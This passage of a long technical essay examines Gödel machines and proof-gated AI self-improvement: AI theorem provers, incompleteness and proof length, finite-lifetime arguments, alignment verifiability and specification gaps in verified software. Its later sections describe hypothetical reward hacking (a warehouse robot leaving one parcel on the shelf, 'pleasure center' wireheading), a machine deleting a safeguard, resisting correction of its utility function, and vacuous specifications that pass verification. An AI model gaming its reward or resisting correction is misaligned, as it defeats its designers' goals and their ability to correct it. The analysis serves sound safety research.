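Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation in the early 2010s. He describes it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His system, Sleight, is a simulated computer on which a running program can read and change its own code, variables and pending function calls. Sleight divides the computation into tiny blocks and allows interruptions between them, so a program on an ordinary desktop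 has about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself.

Steunebrink regarded self-inspection as solved. He was still working on the axioms, which had to describe Sleight's rules inside a program that Sleight was running. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally reason about something that does not change, but this prover is part of the running program it reasons about and takes computing time from the rest of that program.

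At the end of the same year, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) reported that no implementation of the Gödel machine existed. Its criticism of the design is more striking because Steunebrink and Schmidhuber were among the co-authors. The paper argues that the designer must either supply very powerful axioms, which takes great foresight, or accept a search that is probably intractable. The proof must also show that all later rewrites will remain beneficial, which the paper calls "extremely hard indeed". And the design is too abstract to give the searcher any hint about which part of the system to improve.

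Nivel and colleagues built a system that tries small changes and keeps those that work, rather than trying to reduce the computation needed to search for proofs. After watching about 20 hours of interviews between people, it could play either role in such an interview without a mistake, using a vocabulary of 100 words. Their objection to the amount of computation that proof search needs was reasonable in 2013 but is much weaker now. Their objection to what the proof must cover still applies, because a better prover has to prove the same target theorem.

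### Provers that learn where to look

BIOPS works with any choice of P. Designers need to give equal shares to all techniques of the same length only if they know nothing about the task. Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* made ordinary Levin search usable by giving short codes to programs that were likely to help. It combined two solvers for logical puzzles, a slow one that always finishes and a fast one that may run forever, depending on the puzzle and on luck. The slow solver got a third of the time, the fast solver's first attempt another third, and its later attempts the rest. The combination takes at most three times as long as the better solver. This approach makes the search less general, since a language that favours some programs makes others harder to reach.

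A language model trained on proofs supplies a far better P. It writes a proof one token (a word or symbol) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If we drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of writing a particular 100-token proof would be about one in 10⁴⁷⁰. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A computer can make that many attempts and use the checker to reject the failures. Success also improves later searches. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that AI systems learn by trial and error to write better Lean code.

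None of this weakens the gate, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, regardless of their source. The machine can also keep Schmidhuber's guarantee by spending half its time on the model's suggestions and half on the original BIOPS. Every technique then keeps at least half its old share of the time, so the search takes at most twice as long as before.

Long proofs remain a problem if the model has to write them in one go. If each token has a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance of getting 10,000 tokens right is about one in 10⁴⁵⁸. But if the proof divides into 100 lemmas of 100 tokens each, the checker can confirm each lemma separately, and a failure means repeating only that lemma. The expected total is then about 3.8 million attempts at lemmas, though the difficulty shifts to choosing the lemmas.

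Claude used the method on a large scale to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Anthropic had expected the project to take several years, but Claude finished it in 11 days. The table compares it with three earlier projects that people completed between 2005 and 2012, as described in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

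| Result | Checker | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a compiler for the language C | Rocq | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4, the core of an operating system | Isabelle/HOL | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| Feit–Thompson theorem in algebra | Rocq | 150,000 | 6 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | 13 million | 11 days, by Claude |

The number of lines is a poor measure of difficulty, since AI systems tend to write long proofs. Claude also had Andrew Wiles's published proof to follow. A known proof makes a system much more likely to find the right lemmas, and a self-modifying system has no such proof for a new rewrite of itself.

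Open problems are a better test, because there the system has to find the argument as well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single model that had tried about 4,000 problems. thezvi puts the average at three hours of computing per solution found. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, and Lean has checked the proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard to compute as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

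Costs still vary enormously. OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Checking a proof takes much less effort than finding one. The Lean community checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof in about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the community used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

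How much faster proof search can become in the worst case is an open question. In 1956, Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. For a system such as ZFC, this problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Many researchers had assumed that no such method exists, and also the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that one standard problem of this kind needs time exponential in its size. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a disproof of the hypothesis in October 2026, which the company says "re-opens questions" about how fast such tasks could be. The disproof does not supply a fast general method for finding proofs, but a self-modifying system can manage without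 one because it has to prove only the statements that its own rewrites raise.

### Verifying software

Proofs about programs are closer to what a self-modifier needs than proofs about prime numbers. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Many libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the statement for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes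 of memory, so ordinary testing had missed it for years.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is imperfect because the seL4 proof shows that the system does everything its specification requires, while Claude's proofs mostly show that certain failures cannot happen. Claude's proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. Still, nobody would have paid experts to spend months on each of the 123 libraries, so in practice the alternative until now was to have no proof.

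According to Anthropic's announcement, some of the proofs cover every input up to a set size. Running the program on each of those inputs would prove the same result, so incompleteness did not rule out a proof. But a proof by cases would be far too long, so Claude had to find a general argument short enough to write down.

The search also includes working out what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested this with 21 known bugs in four software projects. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for where the argument failed. It found eight of the bugs when given only the source code, and all 21 when also given the rule the code was supposed to obey. Part of the gain must come from the rule acting as a hint about the bug. But the result fits Metz's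 observation that someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it.

When a gate requires only a proof that new code gives the same output in fewer steps, the old code specifies most of what has to be proved. AI provers can now easily handle rewrites such as the change from insertion sort to merge sort. For a learning system, the target theorem is that a newly trained version will earn more reward, which depends on an environment that the axioms describe only loosely. More efficient proof search cannot make up for missing axioms or remove the noise in the evidence that led Wu and colleagues to use statistical tests.

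### Whether incompleteness becomes the main limit

As search costs fall, the machine misses fewer improvements in total, and incompleteness accounts for a growing share of those it still misses.

Some provable improvements will stay out of reach however good the prover is, because whatever limit on proof length we calculate from a theorem's length, some theorems of T have only longer proofs. If such a limit held for every theorem, a program could decide whether T proves a given statement by checking every proof up to that limit, and no program can do this.

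So far, search cost appears to have limited which proofs were found. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the company had also tried other major problems without success, and that it had not solved any Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 6 October it had proved only a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but by mid-November Alpöge and Claude had the full proof. Better searches later found proofs, so the earlier failures did not mean that none existed. Most of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October run remained unsolved, but that alone does not establish whether any of them is unprovable.

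If incompleteness became the main limit, one sign would be that larger computers and better models stopped helping. New provers would all fail to find proofs for certain ordinary rewrites, but would quickly find them for others of similar size and purpose. This would be weak evidence, because provers would also fail if the proofs existed but were very long.

Designers could get better evidence by letting the prover also search in a stronger system, such as T with Con(T) as an extra axiom. The gate would still accept only proofs in T, but the machine would list the rewrites it had proved only in the stronger system. Some of these might still have a proof in T that the prover hadn't found, since extra axioms can make proofs much shorter. To rule that out, the prover could try to show in T that the target theorem implies Con(T), as the theorem does for the sorting routine that tests whether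 the length of its list encodes a contradiction. If T is consistent, such a result means that T has no proof of the target theorem, so the machine can stop looking for one. A growing list of useful rewrites of this kind would show that incompleteness was limiting the machine's self-improvement, and its designers could then decide whether they trusted the extra axiom.

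## Does a finite lifetime remove the incompleteness limit or turn it into a cost?

The excluded improvements described so far all depend on claims about infinitely many cases, such as every input or every future step. Schmidhuber replies that these infinite domains are irrelevant to a Gödel machine because it will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. He is largely right as a point of logic, but some of the proofs that a finite lifetime makes available are too long to find, or even to write down.

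The sorting routine fails only if a list's length n is the code number of a T-proof of 0 = 1, so T cannot prove it correct for every n. But if the axioms include the assumption that the machine will never receive a list with more than 10¹² entries, T only has to cover lengths up to that bound. These numbers have at most about 40 binary digits, enough to encode five characters of text. T can prove case by case that none of them encodes a proof of 0 = 1, so incompleteness no longer excludes the routine.

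### When the target theorem is a finite calculation

The same reasoning applies to any target theorem if the axioms limit the machine's life to N steps and describe its environment completely. The utilities of switching and not switching can then each be found by a finite calculation. T can prove the result of any finite calculation, so it proves the target theorem if the theorem is true and refutes it otherwise.

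The axioms have to include an upper limit on the lifetime. Schmidhuber allows a lifetime that nobody knows in advance, and without an upper limit, proofs in T must again cover lifetimes of every length. A designer can avoid this by choosing a generous limit, such as 10³⁰ steps.

The kind of numbers used for probabilities and rewards also matters. Moser and colleagues show that a program can compute an agent's exact score in an environment if there are finitely many actions and observations, the agent has limited computing time per step, and all probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can calculate. If a program can only approximate the probabilities or rewards, it may never determine whether two scores are equal.

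This affects Schmidhuber's two versions of the target theorem differently. In the standard version, the claim is that switching is strictly better. If it is, a close enough approximation will show the difference, so the claim is a Σ1 statement and T can prove it. In the relaxed version, the claim is that switching is at least as good, which is a Π1 statement. T may be unable to prove it when the two options are exactly equal, but then the machine loses nothing by not switching.

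Some machines that run forever also avoid the incompleteness limit. If rewards stay within fixed limits and each step's reward counts for less than the one before by a constant factor, everything after some distant step adds too little to change the comparison. If the axioms also specify an environment that a program can simulate, T can prove every strict improvement. Incompleteness can exclude an improvement only if events in the arbitrarily distant future can still affect the comparison or the axioms leave open which of infinitely many environments is the real one.

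### Checking every proposal

Moser and colleagues' third theorem describes a search that works within such limits. The designer sets how many steps each program may run, how many proposals to consider, and how long each proposal may take to generate. The search runs the current program up to the step limit and records its score. It then goes through the proposals in turn, skips any that take too long to generate, runs the others up to the same step limit, and returns the first one with a better score.

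This search always halts, and any program it returns is better within the time limit. If every proposal arrives in time and at least one is better, the search finds a better one. With limits of a billion steps and 1,000 proposals, it needs about 2 × 10¹² steps, or just over half an hour at a billion steps per second. The limits can be any computable functions of the current program and the proposal generator.

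The candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted cannot make this search choose wrongly within the time limit. It has to compute the search's verdict before it produces any output, and this takes longer than the limit because the search itself runs candidates for up to the full limit. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0, and the search correctly rejects it. No cleverer candidate could do better, because the search runs each program and scores it by whatever it outputs in time. If the rejected candidate keeps running, however, it eventually outputs 1, so the search has still missed an improvement according to the score without a time limit.

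Exhaustive checking takes a lot of computation once a program interacts with an environment. If the environment sends one bit per step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories of 100 steps, and checking them at 10¹⁸ per second would take about 40,000 years.

The machine also cannot try out its candidates in the real world. Schmidhuber points out that measuring a behaviour's lifetime reward takes a lifetime, so the machine could test only one. He wants proofs to replace such tests because a proof can be much shorter than the process it describes. A finite lifetime guarantees that a proof exists, though not necessarily a short one.

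### How long it takes to rule out a contradiction

For one family of statements, logicians know quite precisely how long the proofs must be. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols. T cannot prove Con(T), the same statement with no limit on length, but it can prove Con(T, n) for any particular n by checking all strings of up to n symbols. The number of these strings grows exponentially with n.

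Pudlák (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that much shorter proofs exist. T can't define truth for all its own statements, but it can define truth for statements up to any given complexity. For a given n, it can therefore prove that all axioms short enough to appear in proofs of at most n symbols are true and that the inference rules preserve truth. It then shows that every line is true in proofs of one symbol, two symbols and so on up to n. Since 0 = 1 is false, none of these proofs ends with it. The length of this argument is polynomial in n for Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZF, and proportional to n for many systems with a finite list of axioms.

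Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also used a finite version of Gödel's argument to prove that T can't do much better. Let D be the sentence "D has no T-proof with n or fewer symbols". If D had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts D. The whole derivation would take m symbols, where m is somewhat larger than n. So D follows from Con(T, m), the statement that T has no contradiction within m symbols, and T can prove this implication very briefly. If T could prove Con(T, m) in far fewer than n symbols, it could therefore prove D in fewer than n symbols, which is impossible if T is consistent.

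The shortest proof of Con(T, n) thus has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on T. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cites Pudlák's stronger bound of n/(log n)². If we add Con(T) as an axiom, the proof needs only about log n symbols, roughly as many as it takes to write n. The table shows how the lengths grow for a system with a finite list of axioms, ignoring constant factors.

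| n | Binary strings to check one by one | Symbols in the shortest T-proof | Symbols with Con(T) as an axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10^301,030 | 2,500 to 1 million | 20 |
| 1 billion | 10^(3 × 10⁸) | 1 million to 1 billion | 30 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10^(3 × 10³⁰⁰) | 10²⁹⁵ to 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 |

A self-modifier would need the first row to verify a sorting routine that fails whenever the text in a list spells out a T-proof of 0 = 1. Nobody could test this routine on every list of a million characters, but T has a proof of manageable length that covers them all. In the last row, no computer could store the T-proof or receive a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ characters. Schmidhuber's reply works well for this family of statements because the proof's length is at most polynomial in the length of the longest input the machine can read.

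The same method weakens the Löbian obstacle. T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, but it can prove this for statements that have T-proofs of up to n symbols. That is enough for an agent to trust a successor with the same axioms, provided no later version uses a longer proof. The proof that justifies this trust gets longer as n increases.

The proofs may have to be much longer if T has to rule out short contradictions in a system stronger than itself. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) studies conjectures that would serve as finite versions of Gödel's theorems. According to *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019), one of them amounts to the claim that no finitely axiomatized system has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S, n) for every consistent, finitely axiomatized system S. If this conjecture holds, then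 for every fixed checker, some finite consistency claims would be hard to prove, even though they would be easy to prove with other axioms.

A proof of the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. In 2018, a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Polynomial Consistency Proofs* called the general question wide open but gave some exceptions. For example, PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for a slightly stronger system, PA plus a weakened form of Con(PA).

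### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

In 1936 Gödel observed that stronger axioms can drastically shorten proofs of statements that the old axioms already prove. An example is the statement "this statement has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 10^(10¹⁰⁰). If such a proof existed, PA could also prove that it exists, which would refute the statement. So if PA is consistent, there is no such proof and the statement is true. PA can prove the statement by checking every string with fewer than a googolplex symbols, but any proof in PA needs at least a googolplex symbols. With Con(PA) as an axiom, the argument for the statement's truth becomes a short proof.

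Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that if a theory T contains basic arithmetic, adding any axiom A that T does not already prove shortens the proofs of some of T's theorems. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has a proof of k symbols with A, but no proof of f(k) or fewer symbols without it.

Their argument, given in Pudlák's 1998 survey, uses theorems of the form "A or B". Adding A as an axiom gives all of these short proofs. If f limited the length of their proofs in T, a program could decide whether T proves "A or B" by checking every proof up to that limit. It could then decide whether B follows from T together with "not A", which no program can do for every B. So the result holds for every new axiom, but the theorems whose proofs it shortens are of little use to a self-modifier, which would want to know B itself.

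Switching to another system can also make proofs much shorter without adding theorems about the original subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZFC with classes, which may be too large to be sets, but proves exactly the same statements about sets. One such statement is that no proof of a contradiction in ZFC has h or fewer symbols, where h is a tower of n 2s. For n = 5, h is 2^65,536. Pudlák reports that GB can prove this statement in about n² symbols, ignoring a constant factor, whereas ZFC needs at least a fixed positive power of h. The finite version of Gödel's argument rules out a short proof in ZFC. A self-modifier based on ZFC could switch to GB for statements about sets, in the way Milawa switches checkers, because ZFC can prove that GB adds no new theorems about sets.

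The choice of logic can matter as much as the choice of axioms. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos described a "curious inference" about a function f that grows extremely fast. Here f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Three of Boolos's premises define f. The other two are that the number 1 has a property D and that if a number has D, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

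First-order logic can express claims about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that a first-order proof of one result, without intermediate lemmas, needs on the order of f(5, 5) steps, more than the universe could hold. First-order logic cannot express the lemma that would help, because that lemma is about properties. Second-order logic can, and Boolos used it to give a short proof.

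In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic. People had to supply suitable shorthand notation, but the provers then discovered the lemmas and found a short proof. No improvement in search could have produced a usable proof in the weaker logic. A designer who bases the checker on ZF avoids this particular limit, because sets can take the place of properties.

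It is unclear how often ordinary statements have such long proofs. Pudlák wrote in 1998 that logicians could prove large lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems.

### One halting machine or all finite machines

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the finite reply to AI safety. They call a system aligned if a judge function, a program that the designer supplies, approves its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide this for arbitrary programs, so they recommend designs that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If each input has L bits, the designer can check alignment by running the network on all 2^L inputs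 and passing each output to the judge.

Melo and colleagues call this problem decidable "though intractable". A prompt of 100 characters has about 800 bits, so there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible prompts. They suggest designing systems with limits on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would finish 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks. They also stress that a system can always halt without being aligned, and that a model that halts on each call may still run forever when an agent program calls it in a loop. A counter that stops the whole agent guarantees that it halts.

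They also offer a method that requires less checking, because it covers only inputs that actually occur. The judge checks each output before the system releases it, and an approved default replaces any output the judge rejects. But this filter cannot certify an improvement, because the default answers may be worse than those of the old program.

Melo and colleagues add that verifying a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which takes a still larger one to verify. This overstates the memory needed. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M states, so if it is still running after 2^M steps, it has repeated a state and will never halt. The verifier needs about M bits to simulate the computer and another M to count the steps. The main obstacle is time, because the verifier may have to simulate all 2^M steps.

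Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting systems to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty. He accepts that one fixed finite system can in principle be checked exhaustively, but a self-modifying system may turn itself into a different finite system, so he asks for a guarantee that covers all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. For any program, we can write a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts, because the record of a halting run is itself a finite structure. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore let us list the programs that never halt, which is impossible.

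Trakhtenbrot's theorem covers structures of every size. If the machine's memory is limited to M bits, it has only finitely many possible successors, and the theorem does not apply. It would become relevant if the machine could add hardware indefinitely. Schmidhuber allows a Gödel machine to build itself faster hardware, but a designer can still write an upper limit on its size into the axioms. The theorem also rules out only a single method that works for all sentences. T can still prove some particular sentences for every size at once, such as the claim that merge sort works on lists of any length.

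Gumbau Mezquita's second argument is that checking even one finite system can take too much computation. Deciding whether a fixed structure meets a specification can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Going through them at 10¹⁸ per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years.

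This is a worst case over specifications, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that many specifications are easier. He also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications cannot be verified faster than exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. We also can't infer much about selected programs from a worst case. Claude's proofs about software libraries, for example, did not need to go through every input.

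| Result | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs, with no time limit | No procedure decides every case |
| Moser and colleagues' third theorem | A limited number of proposals, each with a time limit | Exhaustive checking works for the score with the time limit |
| Melo and colleagues' halting systems | One system and all inputs of L bits | Checking takes up to 2^L runs |
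| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | All first-order sentences and finite structures of every size | No program lists the sentences true in all structures |
| PSPACE-hardness | The hardest specifications as their size grows | No polynomial-time method for all of them unless P = PSPACE |

Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to repeated self-modification. He proves that, for certain rules by which a program rewrites itself, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite preserves a given safety property. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

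A system can keep changing in ways that are easy to prove safe. For example, suppose version k of a program prints the number k and halts. Each version behaves differently, but one simple proof shows that they all halt and print only digits. A proof gate also doesn't need to decide every case, because it can reject any rewrite that comes without a proof.

### How far the two limits are separate

If the machine has a known finite lifetime and a completely described environment, every true target theorem has a proof, but incompleteness can still make that proof very long. The machine can use a proof only if it is much shorter than the calculation it replaces, and short proofs often rely on a general statement. For example, T can prove that merge sort works on lists of every length and apply this to the lists that the machine will meet. If T cannot prove the general statement, it has to prove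 the claim about those lists another way, which can take a longer proof. The extra length is modest for Con(T, n) at realistic values of n, but prohibitive for Gödel's googolplex statement.

Some proofs are also long for reasons unrelated to incompleteness. Some finite calculations may have no shortcut in any system we trust, in which case no reasonable new axiom would shorten their proofs.

A better prover cannot help when T has no proof, or when the shortest T-proof is too long for any computer to store. A new axiom might help in both cases, so a machine with a finite lifetime can still need stronger axioms than its designer provided. But the known examples involve consistency statements, self-reference or extremely fast-growing functions, and none is a rewrite that a designer would otherwise want.

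## What does a proof leave open when the goal or the world is described wrongly?

If a system changes its own program only after proving that the change is an improvement, incompleteness and search cost can only make it keep the program it has. A specification gap can also make it replace a good program with a bad one, even if every proof it relies on is valid.

### Three descriptions that the checker cannot test

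The checker assumes that the axioms about the goal, the environment and the hardware are correct. It cannot test whether they match what the designer wanted or how the world works, so an error in any of them can lead it to approve a harmful change.

Suppose a Gödel machine controls a warehouse robot. The designer wants many deliveries, but the machine gets reward at every step at which a sensor detects a parcel on the delivery shelf. T can prove that the machine gets more reward if the robot leaves one parcel on the shelf forever than if it clears the shelf for the next one, so the checker approves a rewrite that stops all further deliveries. Schmidhuber mentions an extreme case where the machine gets the most reward by repeating a single action that stimulates its "pleasure center". It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting,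 but a designer can create one by accident.

The proof requirement also makes this kind of mistake in the utility function hard to correct, because a new function must be proved better by the standard of the old one. A corrected function would make the robot clear the shelf, which lowers the old reward, so the target theorem for the correction is false.

An error in the description of the environment can lead the machine to remove a safeguard. Suppose the machine handles payment requests and keeps a list of those it has already paid. If one of the axioms is that every message arrives exactly once, T can prove that the list is useless and that deleting it saves time. Real networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and without the list the machine pays that request twice.

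An error about the hardware can make the proof requirement useless. Suppose the axioms say that a bit in memory changes only when an instruction writes to it, but bits in the real memory occasionally flip on their own. After such a flip, the machine may deduce from the axioms a theorem that a certain bit is 0 at time t, and record from its memory another theorem that the same bit is 1 at time t. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the machine can prove the target theorem for any rewrite in a few more lines, even for one that erases the memory.

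Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests axioms that assign probabilities to its behaviour. If a bit is almost certain to be 0 under these axioms, observing a 1 is surprising but does not contradict them. The proofs then establish what will probably happen, but they still depend on the assigned probabilities being right.

### Three accepted updates and a falling score

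A gate can also accept harmful changes when the descriptions of the hardware and the environment are perfect but the score differs slightly from what the designer wanted. Moser and colleagues' example of a benchmark with a time limit shows this over three updates with only six tasks, numbered 0 to 5. The true score counts every task that a program eventually solves.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Score with time limit | True score |
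|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | None | 0 to 5 | None | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1 and 2 | None | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the score with the time limit. None of the programs refers to the gate, and the argument holds even if no adversary is trying to deceive the gate.

Incompleteness does not contribute to this loss. All four programs halt on all six tasks, so T can prove both scores for each program. If the gate had compared true scores, a proof in T could have shown that every one of these updates made the program worse.

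Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. With a long enough limit, p₀ scores 6 and p₃ scores 3, which reveals the loss. Until then, the gate would reject a return to p₀, because p₀ scores only 0 under the short limit. Nobody yet knows how fast the true score can fall if the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule of the longer tests.

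### Where verified software has failed

Bugs in verified software give some idea of where specification gaps occur in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that spread a service over several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation, comparing the systems, and running them while a testing tool duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated disk errors.

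| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | When the network duplicated a packet, a Chapar server applied an old update again and could overwrite a newer one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |
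| Verified protocols, the rules by which the computers stay consistent | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang. Many came from false assumptions about the environment. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that could lose or duplicate packets. Verdi's code assumed that each entry in its on-disk log was complete, but a crash during a write can leave a partial one.

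One Verdi bug involved a function generated from verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the memory reserved for nested calls and crashed. The proof covered what the function computes, but not how much of this memory it needs. Correct reasoning about the protocol could not reveal the bug because the description of the hardware left out the memory limit.

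Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The changed program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their understanding of "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, did not include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The original program did filter out duplicates, so its users were safe, but a self-modifier with the same specification could have proved that the filter was not needed to meet it and removed the filter to save time.

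Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. In a sample of 555 bug reports from one year for four widely used but unverified systems, 12 concerned the corresponding protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the contrast suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they covered.

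Tests of the verified C compiler CompCert gave a similar result. The developers of Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, used it to test 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues count 11 of these in CompCert. Six made CompCert produce wrong code without a warning, and all six were in an unverified part of the compiler. Two others arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a memory offset. The instruction stores this offset in 16 bits, which allows values down to −32,768, but CompCert produced −44,432. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, detected the error.

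The developers of CompCert then extended the verified part. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no wrong-code errors in the newest version, whereas every other compiler in the study had them. Designers can therefore close gaps of this kind once they find them. In these cases they could check the results independently, because other compilers can also compute a C program's correct output. Such a check is often unavailable for a utility function.

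### Specifications written by AI

Experts wrote the specifications of IronFleet and CompCert over months or years. AI systems can now write a program, its specification and the proof together, which leaves open who checks the specification against the original request. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that verification tools are built to compare a program with its specification and offer little help in checking that the specification matches what people meant.

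Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a high verification rate can mean little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat a 2025 method that produces Python programs by way of Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model made ten attempts at each of 164 short programming problems, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the correct output. The verifier checked basic properties of these programs, such as whether they halt, but not whether they solve the problem in general.

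Most of the programs were correct anyway, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests. The example in the method's prompt also has no postcondition, so Claude was following instructions. The verification rate is the problem, because it counts a proof of almost nothing as a success.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some of these failures may come from the tests or from the translation into Rust, the language of the finished programs. But a weak specification can easily let a wrong program pass verification. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be at least 0. A program that returns 0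 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives an even weaker condition, that the length of a list is at least 0, which is true whether or not the program works.

A correct program can also have a poor specification. Vempaty and colleagues checked the specifications of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests on the second set, in part by testing whether each specification accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 of the programs passed all the checks.

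Specifications can also have errors that are harder to notice than an empty condition. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues collected 903 incorrect C programs submitted to programming contests. They gave three models each program and its original task, without revealing that the program was wrong, and asked for a formal specification. Because the program is wrong, a good specification should make verification fail.

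| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Wrong programs that passed verification | Of these, specifications that described the faulty behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 |
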